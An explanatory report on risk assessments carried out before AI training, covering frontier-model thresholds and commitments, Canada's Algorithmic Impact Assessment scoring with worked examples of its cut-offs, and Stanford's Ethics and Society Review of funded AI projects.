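# AI risk assessments before model training: what they cover, who is affected, and whether they change decisions

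## What a risk assessment before training is

A pre-training risk assessment is a document that an organisation writes before it trains an AI model. It covers who the model could harm, which data and abilities could cause that harm, what the organisation will do about it, and what finding would make the organisation delay, change or stop the training. It is a kind of impact assessment, which is a structured forecast of a project's effects on people that planners write before the project goes ahead. Governments, universities and AI companies have tried versions of it, with quite different people and harms in mind.

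Training gives a model its abilities. Software processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit what the developer wants. One continuous stretch of training is called a training run, and a model may go through several.

Organisations also check models after training, and these later checks are more familiar. Evaluators test what a trained model can do. Auditors examine a model in use, or the company behind it, against some standard. Before a release, managers decide whether outsiders should get the model and with what safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a "training risk assessment", which informs decisions about whether and how to train a model, from a "deployment risk assessment", which informs the decision whether to release it.

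Assessing risk before training is worthwhile for two reasons, even though testing the finished model gives firmer evidence than any forecast. First, a model can do damage without being released. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) notes that a dangerous model may leak, be stolen or cause harm inside the company that built it. Second, some choices are hard to reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) deals with models whose weights anyone can download. Users can undo such a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, but they cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. The framework therefore rates filtering hazardous material out of the training data among the most durable defences, and a developer has to do this before training.

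### What a developer knows at each stage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides development into data collection, pretraining, later training, building a usable product, release and monitoring. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The table below adds planning and small trial models to the sequence and groups everything after training under release. In practice the stages overlap.

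| Stage | What the developer knows | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Purpose, budget, intended size, likely dates | Everything, including whether to build the model |
| Data collection | Where the data comes from, whom it covers, some of its gaps and hazards | Sources, filters, labels |
| Small trial models | How small versions behave, and a forecast for the large one | Design, data, size and start date of the main run |
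| Pretraining | Test results from copies saved along the way | Whether to continue, and on what data; undoing what the model has learned means going back to an earlier copy |
| Later training | What the pretrained model can do | Added skills, habits of refusal, the tasks in each further run |
| Release | Test results for the finished model | Access and safeguards; almost nothing once the weights are public |

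In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Belfield lists what a company could tell its government before a large training run: the start and end dates; the make-up of the data; the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations); the expected level of capability; the security of the data centre; and the names of the teams who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Belfield argues that companies already have all of this information, because nobody starts such an expensive project without a plan. The items can also be checked against each other. Compute, running time and quantity of data should be roughly proportional to capability, so a forecast of a modest model from a very large run would be a reason to question the company.

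The main uncertainty is what the model will be able to do. Developers often learn of a capability only after training or even after release, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. To reduce this uncertainty, a developer can train and test several small versions and extrapolate the results to the large model, though this has had mixed success.

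Once pretraining starts, a developer has fewer options and its spending rises. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The developer can still pause and change course, but by then it has a strong financial reason not to.

Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining, and from letting models compute for longer when in use, rather than from size alone. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A large RL run needs its own risk assessment, because one done before pretraining may be out of date by the time RL makes the model good at, say, finding flaws in software.

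### The five parts of an assessment

An invented example shows what goes into the document. A hospital plans to train a model that reads nurses' notes on patients arriving in the emergency department and ranks the patients by urgency. The hospital has ten years of records, each with the urgency score a nurse gave at the time.

The assessors begin by identifying everyone whose interests the model may affect. For a model that prioritises patients, this includes the patients and nurses and, less obviously, former patients whose records become training data and the person who waits four hours because the model put others first. Standards bodies ask for this breadth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites one standard whose list for driverless cars runs from drivers and pedestrians to taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The list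 for a general-purpose model can't be complete, because nobody knows all the uses in advance. The paper also finds that organisations have few systematic methods for involving affected people in the planning, and underuse the ones they have.

The hospital then asks where the records come from, whether the patients agreed to this use of them, and who is missing. Suppose the records cover one wealthy district, and over those ten years the nurses tended to underrate chest pain in women. A model that learns from the nurses' scores will also underrate it, and women with heart attacks will wait longer for care. For each harm, the assessors write down how severe it is, how likely it is, and who it affects.

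Mitigations are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. The hospital could train the model on each patient's eventual diagnosis instead of the nurse's score, add records from a poorer district, and let nurses overrule the ranking. The danger that remains is called the residual risk. Changing the labels and adding the records takes little work before training, but doing so afterward requires training the model again.

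The assessment also needs a decision threshold, which is a level of compute, capability or estimated risk, set in advance, that requires a stated action. For example, the hospital might write that if a small trial model misses more than 2% of heart attacks among either women or men, the full training run will not start until the team has found the cause. Without a threshold, the assessors can describe a grave harm and the project can still go ahead unchanged.

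### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds for frontier models by what they measure. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Such thresholds are convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run begins. But compute is only loosely related to harm, partly because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, it doesn't reflect how people will distribute and adopt the model. The hospital's model would fall far below any such threshold and could still cause deaths.

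A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this once the model exists. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold defines unacceptable harm directly, by its likelihood and severity. Older industries use such thresholds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators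 must usually make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

The hospital example shows how to get from a capability threshold to an estimate of risk. The 2% limit is a capability threshold, which the team can check against old records. Suppose 500 people a year arrive with a heart attack, nurses alone miss 1% of them, and the model would miss 2%. The model then adds 500 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 5 missed patients a year. If one missed patient in ten dies of the delay, the added risk is one death every two years. The hospital cares about this last figure, but it is also the least certain, because it depends on a guess about the one in ten and on the assumption that no nurse overrules the ranking.

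Nobody has ten years of records for a frontier model, and risk estimates are much less reliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds as a matter of principle, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. In their view, the great advantage of setting a risk limit beforehand is that a company cannot decide in hindsight that whatever it found was acceptable. They concede that this also gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates.

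Two objections from Ziosi and colleagues apply to this scheme. The first is that AI developers use different baselines. The hospital compared its model with nurses, but developers variously compare theirs with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise substantially without any model exceeding the allowed increase. The second objection is that capability tests do not reveal some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, a patient whose records the hospital used without permission has grounds for complaint even if the model is accurate.

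The trade-off is worst before training, when the developer can calculate compute but has to forecast capability and base any estimate of risk on that forecast.

### The idea reaches frontier models

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described how such an assessment could work for the largest models. The developer first tests weaker models, from earlier runs and from experiments leading up to the new one, for dangerous abilities or signs that a model would use them harmfully. It uses the results to try to forecast the planned model's abilities and behavior. If the forecast is worrying enough, the developer should delay the run, or pause it if it has already started. It can then study why the problem arose, train a smaller or otherwise weaker model than planned, or adjust the design, data, tasks or techniques used to make the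 model act as intended. Any adjustment should address the cause of the problem and not just improve the test score.

Shevlane and colleagues expected commercial habits to make it harder to delay training. They advise developers to have other useful work ready for the idle chips, and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates. They consider only extreme harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, from misuse or from a model acting against its developer's intentions. They leave out harm from models that do an important job badly, which is the danger in the hospital.

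*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that the leading laboratories should assess risks before training. But the paper lists pre-training risk assessment among practices that were "nascent" and needed further development. It also suggests that developers start a training run only after meeting safety and security milestones.

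At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The qualification applies only to the training assessments. The companies also promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments "as appropriate". In the extreme, they would not develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

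Belfield's 2024 paper proposes that regulators require companies to give a structured, evidence-based argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators must for their plants. It suggests that regulators might eventually also grant or refuse permission for runs, as they do for rocket launches. Belfield thinks this would add little burden, since companies already assess risk when planning.

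Most companies have instead relied on safety frameworks, published policies that link a model's capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or revised one in 2025. Most of these policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and only a minority cover matters such as large-scale discrimination. The company promises to add specified protections if evaluators find that a model has a given ability. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks also provided for halting development at the highest level of danger. But test results usually trigger these commitments, and testing requires a model, so a company can follow its policy closely and still do most of its assessment after the main training run has begun.

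### Evidence that an assessment changed something

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". Two kinds of evidence would help show whether risk assessments before training are effective.

The more direct evidence is a training run that an organisation stopped, delayed or redesigned for a reason that appears in the assessment. The assessment has to come before the decision, so both need dates. Other explanations also need checking, because a company may postpone a run for lack of chips or on a regulator's orders and mention safety only afterwards. In the hospital's case, convincing evidence would be a dated assessment that predicts the problem with women's chest pain, a trial model that crosses the 2% threshold, and a decision to relabel the records that refers to both.

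The alternative is a comparison showing that projects with an assessment cause less harm than similar projects without one. A comparison can pick up effects that nobody recorded, such as a team dropping a bad idea because it would have to defend the idea in writing, but it is much harder to carry out. Organisations that volunteer for assessments are probably more careful to begin with, so their better record may have nothing to do with the assessment. A legal duty that starts on a fixed date, or applies only above a fixed project size, would allow a fairer comparison, provided that somebody counts the harms from projects both with and without the duty. For general-purpose AI that counting has barely begun, and Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring is one reason it is hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

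A published assessment or a signed commitment is weaker evidence, since it shows only that someone produced the document. A training run that goes ahead unchanged also proves little, because the assessors may have missed the danger or there may have been none to find.

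## Canada's scoring questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's federal government requires a risk assessment for software that helps officials decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a permit. This Algorithmic Impact Assessment has about a hundred questions, and the answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the department must provide. The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees the management of departments. The directive took effect in 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020.

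The questionnaire covers affected people and possible harms in some detail, but it covers training data less well. A high score brings extra duties but never requires a project to stop.

### Who completes it, and when

Responsibility lies with the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department head names. The directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, meaning a decision that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

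The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows that the directive can cover very simple technology. Its examples include a tool that filters résumés, one that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and one that summarises an applicant's file for an officer. The last is covered even though the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover spam filters or software that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every field. About 97 institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. National security systems are also formally excluded, but the guide urges departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

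Departments should complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production and starts to affect real people, according to the Government of Canada's page on the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They then publish the later version. If a department builds its own model, it completes the first version before training.

The directive itself is less demanding than this guidance. It requires departments to complete and release the assessment before production, and it exempts research and testing. A team could therefore train a model as an experiment, decide that it works well, and only then complete the questionnaire. The guide is meant to prevent this by having teams plan for compliance while they develop any system that will later fall under the directive. But many departments buy their software, and a vendor may have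 trained the model years before anyone in government saw it. Even a prompt assessment of these products usually comes too late to influence training. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that outside vendors had developed 38% of the AI systems in the federal register and departments 43%.

### What departments have to answer

The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The wording below comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

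The department states whether the programme serves "equity denied groups", whether there is anyone it should not apply the system to, and whether the system would create barriers for people with disabilities. It identifies the clients who would suffer the most serious negative effects and rates the harm to a person whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. If the system will handle only some clients, the department considers whether excluding the others could disadvantage them.

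The questionnaire offers four answers on how reversible the effects are, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and four on how long they last, from brief to perpetual. The department then rates the possible effects on people's rights; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; their finances; and the environment. It rates each from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explains each rating in writing.

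The questions on data cover who collected it, whether it includes personal information, whether the training data is representative of the clients, and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. The department may answer "unsure" to the last two if it explains why. The mitigation questions cover whom the department has consulted and whether people will have a way to challenge a decision.

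Earlier versions left much less room for explanation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews and found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. The form used yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, without letting departments elaborate, and it asked only about the general type of training data. The 2025 changes address part of this criticism by having departments describe the model, justify their choice of it, and explain how they checked the data for bias. Departments still write these explanations themselves, though they should be ready to supply documents if asked.

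### From answers to duties

Each risk answer adds points to the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169. Each safeguard adds points to a separate mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. The Government of Canada combines them as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

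A department needs at least 62 of the 77 points (80 per cent, rounded up) to qualify for the deduction. The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Except where the table below notes a difference, the duties it lists appear in both the directive's 2023 version and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the directive's latest amendment.

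| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Little or none; reversible and brief | Moderate; likely reversible, short-term | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | Very high; irreversible, perpetual |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
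| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Gender-based Analysis Plus is the government's method for assessing how a policy affects people differently by gender, age, disability, race and other characteristics. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, taking legal advice, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision. The draft also requires notice to everyone that a system is involved, including at Level I, where the 2023 version required none. From Level II upward, people who are refused something would be told the main reasons.

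These levels are decision thresholds, but none of them rules a system out. At Level IV the Treasury Board can withhold approval, but no rule specifies when it should. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Such a list would prohibit these uses whatever the questionnaire's result.

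### An invented benefit system

Suppose a department wants to automate applications for a disability benefit. It plans to train a model on 60,000 past applications and the officers' decisions on them, then use the model to approve or refuse new ones. The maximum scores in this table are real, but the department's points are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Department's points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
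| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 10 | 3 |
| Other mitigation measures | 67 | 57 |
| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **60** |

The mitigation score is 60 ÷ 77 = 78%, just below the 80% needed for a deduction. The current score is 95, and 95 ÷ 169 = 56%, which puts the system at Level III. An officer must make every final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system.

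Suppose the team changes one answer, promising to publish its procedure for testing the data for bias, and that this is worth two points. The mitigation score rises to 62, or 81%, and the department qualifies for the deduction. The current score becomes 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, which is 48% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The model may now refuse applicants without an officer's decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. The model, the data and the harm to a disabled person who is wrongly refused are all unchanged.

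The mitigation deduction has an unusually sharp cut-off. The first 61 mitigation points have no effect on the level, and the 62nd takes 15% off the raw score. If scores are whole numbers, strong mitigation moves a system from Level III to Level II when the raw score is between 87 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III when it is between 129 and 149. At other scores within Levels III and IV, it doesn't change the level. Some reward is defensible, because without one a department couldn't improve its score by adding safeguards. But the score doesn't depend on whether a safeguard addresses the main danger, so good audit records might help a department earn the deduction even if its model refuses people it should accept.

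Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consults nobody but gets full marks for everything else scores 67, or 87%, and still qualifies for the deduction.

Departments also get credit for intentions in the design-phase version. Its questions include whether the department "will" test for bias or consult the people most affected, and the team answers the same questions in the past tense before production. If the team has broken a promise and answers honestly, the system could move back up a level, but the team will already have trained the model.

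Departments can also get a lower score by not investigating harm, because the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. Suppose the benefit team does not know how long a wrongful refusal affects someone or how hard it is to put right, and its raw score falls by 11 points as a result. The system then scores 84, or 49.7%, which places it at Level II without any deduction. If the team had investigated those questions and found serious harm, it would face stricter duties.

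### Environmental assessment and AI Now's proposal

Governments wrote forecasts of harm long before they used machine learning. The United States' National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects, and the alternatives, before going ahead. Because the law governs procedure, an agency that has properly examined the damage may still decide to accept it, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 1989. Canada's directive goes further by requiring specific protections when a score is high, but it also lets the government decide whether to proceed.

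In 2018 Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker adapted this approach to algorithms in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal from the AI Now Institute at New York University. They wanted public agencies to assess their own systems for effects on fairness and to give outside researchers enough access to study those effects over time. Agencies would publish their assessments before acquiring a system and invite public comments. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

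Canadian officials were already drafting their directive when AI Now's proposal came out. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the drafting from October 2017 to March 2019. Like AI Now's scheme, the Canadian one includes self-assessment and publication, but it has no public comment period, and departments publish the assessment before a system goes into production rather than before they acquire it. By the time members of the public can read the assessment and object, the department has already bought or built the system.

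Environmental assessment has a longer record, and research on it suggests that timing is a persistent problem. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, covers assessments of proposed regulations and strategic environmental assessments, which examine plans and programmes. It cites Turnpenny and colleagues, who found in 2009 that officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start regulatory assessments late in policymaking. In 2020 the OECD found the same in the Netherlands, where officials had little room left to consider alternatives. The review concludes that governments often do only minimal impact assessments and do not achieve their aims with them. It adds that much of this literature comes from academic journals, which tend to be more critical.

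These findings cover when officials did the assessments and how thoroughly, but not how many roads or dams were rerouted as a result, so they cannot be used to estimate the success rate of Canada's questionnaire. The point about timing probably applies to software too, because officials who have spent the budget and dropped the alternatives will find it hard to change course whatever they are building. Other parts of the comparison are less certain. A department can retrain a model or switch it off more easily than it can remove a dam, so a late assessment of software may still be useful. However, harm from software may be harder to detect. Scientists can measure a river before and after construction, but when software wrongly refuses someone, the only record may be a closed file.

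### What the questionnaire has changed

The government released its first register of AI systems in November 2025. Das and colleagues counted 409 systems from 42 institutions, with 39%, or about 160, in production. Comparing the number of published assessments with those 160 systems would not be a fair test of compliance, because the register and the directive do not cover the same set of systems. Departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, for work that may involve no administrative decision, such as drafting or searching documents. The register also includes the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt. Simple rule-based software would not appear in the register, but the directive covers it.

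The register is not an independent check either, because the Government of Canada compiled it from existing sources, including the published impact assessments, parliamentary answers, access-to-information requests, and inventories of services and personal data. A department that never assessed a system may also have left it out of the other records.

Individual assessments are easy to find on the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal. One, released in November 2025 and modified in March 2026, covers a model that helps immigration officers assess applications to extend study permits. But officials seem to have had no routine way to tell how many departments complied. One goal of the fourth review, which began in 2024, was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign off on a report about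 each system before the system went into production, and that the secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports.

The reviews changed the rules. After the third one, in April 2023, the government widened the directive's scope and strengthened the requirements on bias testing, explanations and expert review. It amended the directive again on June 24, 2025, and added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. In the drafts, officials added questions about training data to the questionnaire but proposed dropping the requirement to publish a description of the training data, or a link to it, for Level III and IV systems. They wanted to reduce duplication between notices and explanations, but their new list of what an explanation must contain includes the data fed into the system in use, not the data used to train it.

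The overview of the fourth review gives no example of a department that redesigned or abandoned a system because of its score, and improvements to the rules are not evidence that the systems improved.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system shows why such evidence is hard to get. The system finds files where recalculating the benefit would make no difference, so that officers can work on other cases. The assessment, which used an older version of the tool, gives a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The department therefore needed no expert review, no Gender-based Analysis Plus and, under the rules at the time, no notice to clients. The assessment also says that if a client asks about a file, an officer goes ahead with the recalculation. We could credit the questionnaire with this safeguard only if we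 knew that an earlier design lacked it. The design-phase version of the assessment could show this, but departments only have to publish the final one. Publishing both, with dates, would take little extra work and would let outsiders see what changed.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, found preliminary evidence that completing an impact assessment changed how students saw an AI system's risks and experts' responsibility for dealing with them. The 38 students took on roles such as product manager, completed one of three existing assessments for an imagined generative AI system, and answered questions before and after. They had no ministerial deadline or vendor contract, so the study provides little evidence about whether a government department would act on a similar change in view.

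### Who decides what counts as an impact

The department that wants the system also answers the questions about it. It decides whether a wrongful refusal has "moderate" or "high" impact, and the difference may settle which duties apply. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) draw on the history of impact assessment in several fields to argue that people construct impacts when they choose which harms to measure, how to measure them and who must answer for them. Even an honest organisation may therefore settle on measures that make sense internally but are too far from the harm that people experience.

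In the benefit system, for example, the department might measure wrongful refusals by counting successful appeals, because it already has those figures. A woman whom the model wrongly refuses might be too ill to appeal, give up her flat and move in with her daughter, who cuts her working hours to look after her. Because nobody contested the refusal, the department would count it as a correct decision. The daughter would not appear in the figures at all, and most of the questionnaire would not cover her either, because it is about "clients" and she is only related to one.

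Still, somebody has to choose the measures, since there would be no score or threshold without them, and officials who run a programme know more about it than most outsiders do. Publication also gives critics something specific to dispute. Metcalf and colleagues recommend improving impact assessment rather than abandoning it, by measuring impacts as close to the actual harm as possible and drawing on several kinds of expertise, including that of the affected communities. For the benefit system, this could mean phoning a sample of refused applicants six months later instead of waiting for appeals.

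Some people are missing from the training data, and the questionnaire can easily fail to reveal this. Suppose 100,000 people qualify for the benefit, and 5,000 of them live in remote northern communities. The application requires a specialist's letter, and the nearest specialist is a flight away, so only 1,000 northerners are among the 60,000 people who have applied. They make up 5% of those who qualify but 1.7% of the training data. The questionnaire requires the department to state whether its training data is representative of "the clients being served". The department can truthfully answer yes, because northerners are also 1.7% of those clients. It can then train the model on past decisions, which would teach the model to reject applications without a specialist's letter.

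### Finding and consulting the people affected

To notice the northerners, assessors have to compare the records with the whole population the decision could reach. Census figures or health surveys can give a rough estimate of who qualifies, by region, age and type of disability. Half-finished applications show where people give up. Clinics, advocacy groups and front-line staff often know why, and can identify people missing from every dataset, such as the daughter. Under the draft rules for Gender-based Analysis Plus, departments should also identify gaps where data is unavailable, but that analysis is compulsory only from Level II.

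Consultation is most useful while the team is still deciding what the model should learn. If northern clinics explain the trouble with the letters before training, the department can accept a nurse's report instead, have officers review old refusals based on a missing letter, and train on the corrected decisions. The questionnaire records the stage of each consultation, from concept and data collection through to monitoring. Departments also state whether they will consult the people most affected, and may answer no if they explain why.

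Sometimes the people at risk have no dealings with the programme. In San José, California, companies used images of the city's streets to train software to detect objects such as potholes and illegal dumping, and also tents and vehicles in which people might be living. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the institute and the city's digital privacy office had been developing an assessment process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. A homeless person is unlikely to answer a government survey about computer vision, but an organisation that works with homeless people can raise objections for them. That organisation may not represent everyone it serves, so the assessors should record whom they failed to reach.

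Expert review is a check on the department's own judgement, but its independence varies. Canada's directive accepts reviewers from universities and non-governmental organisations, but also federal experts and contractors whom the department pays. Under the draft amendment, reviewers would examine the impact assessment as well as the system. Departments could no longer publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal as an alternative to expert review, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover both the technical and the ethical questions.

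The weakness of the peer review requirement is that a department's own answers determine whether it applies. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that the requirement begins at Level II, so a team that underestimates the harm and arrives at Level I has no reviewer to correct it. The secretariat could close this gap by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to outside experts. Timing would remain a problem, because the directive requires the review before production, which may be long after training. Reviewers have more influence if they see a project before it is funded, as a panel at Stanford University does with proposals for AI research.

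## Stanford's review of AI projects before they are funded

Since 2020, researchers who want money from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics reads the explanation and may send it back with questions. HAI releases the money only after this process, the Ethics and Society Review, is complete.

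American universities have Institutional Review Boards, which protect the people who take part in research. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team that trains a model on existing data may also have no participants. Most AI research at Stanford therefore goes ahead without a board reviewing it, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who founded Stanford's review.

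Even when a project has human participants, researchers may consider only the risks to them. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the review's founders, recalls a team developing wearable robots. It had planned carefully for its volunteers' safety but had not considered the privacy problems that could arise once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

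The founders tied the review to funding because even researchers who don't need a board's approval need grants. A voluntary service would have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject.

### From proposal to payment

Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. Under the original instructions, they describe risks to the society the research is aimed at, to vulnerable groups within it, and to the rest of the world, including countries where somebody might abuse the results.

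The template in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests that researchers describe each risk, state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their own design applies that principle. In one example, a team collecting data for software that senses people's wellbeing might recruit too few people on low incomes. The principle is that training and test data should include the communities the software is likely to affect, so the team commits to recruiting low-income participants.

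The founders added the part about mitigation after seeing early statements in which researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

HAI first judges all proposals on merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund to the review panel. At least two panellists read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. The first panellists came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy. They included no representatives of the communities the research might affect, which the founders call an obvious limitation.

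Each panellist writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which to clear and which to send back. Every team receives the comments, but only teams whose proposals are sent back have to reply. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks, and the team's replies and promises are added to its original statement. If the team and the panel can't agree, HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

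### What teams changed

In the first year, researchers on one of the large projects planned to develop AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked what would happen if the team rewarded a tutor for keeping students engaged over the long term. Suppose an hour of help raises a confident student's chance of staying on the course from 80% to 90%, and a struggling student's from 20% to 25%. A tutor rewarded for the total number of students who stay will learn to spend the hour on the confident student. The students most likely to drop out, who are often poor, would get the least help. A team can avoid this with little work if it notices the problem before training, while it is still choosing the reward.

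The panel also asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whose data the team would use. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test the system with diverse groups of students, and to work with experts in educational equity. They gave a weaker answer about the reward, saying that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and the panel accepted that.

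A second project, led by the civil engineer Sarah Billington, used sensors and machine learning to make a building respond to its occupants' wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes the panel's concern that employers could use the system to watch their staff. The team had not thought hard about how a future employer might use the sensors. After the review, it began considering new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and it expanded its research into how people want others to use their information. Billington says the team was already discussing privacy and the review deepened that discussion, so the review was only partly responsible for these changes.

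Some teams promised much less. A team developing a way to sense stress at work told the panel how it would protect its data, but not what it would do early in the research to address risks that could arise once the technology left the laboratory. The team eventually agreed to explain in its papers the system's privacy protections and why they matter. The panel judged this appropriate to the level of risk and recommended the project, although an employer could still buy a version without the protections.

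### The first-year evaluation

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column includes only issues the researchers had not raised themselves.

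| Issue | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse of the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an Institutional Review Board | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |

The panel found at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 proposals. This is some of the better evidence for the review because it comes from the documents and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. It shows that outside readers notice risks that a team has missed or left out. But panellists suggested specific mitigations for only six projects, and several researchers wanted more help. One complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

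The founders then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants. Twenty-six people from 23 projects answered, and 15 of them (58%) agreed that the review had influenced their project's design. Five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". All 26 were willing to go through the review again, though about eight would do so only if they had to.

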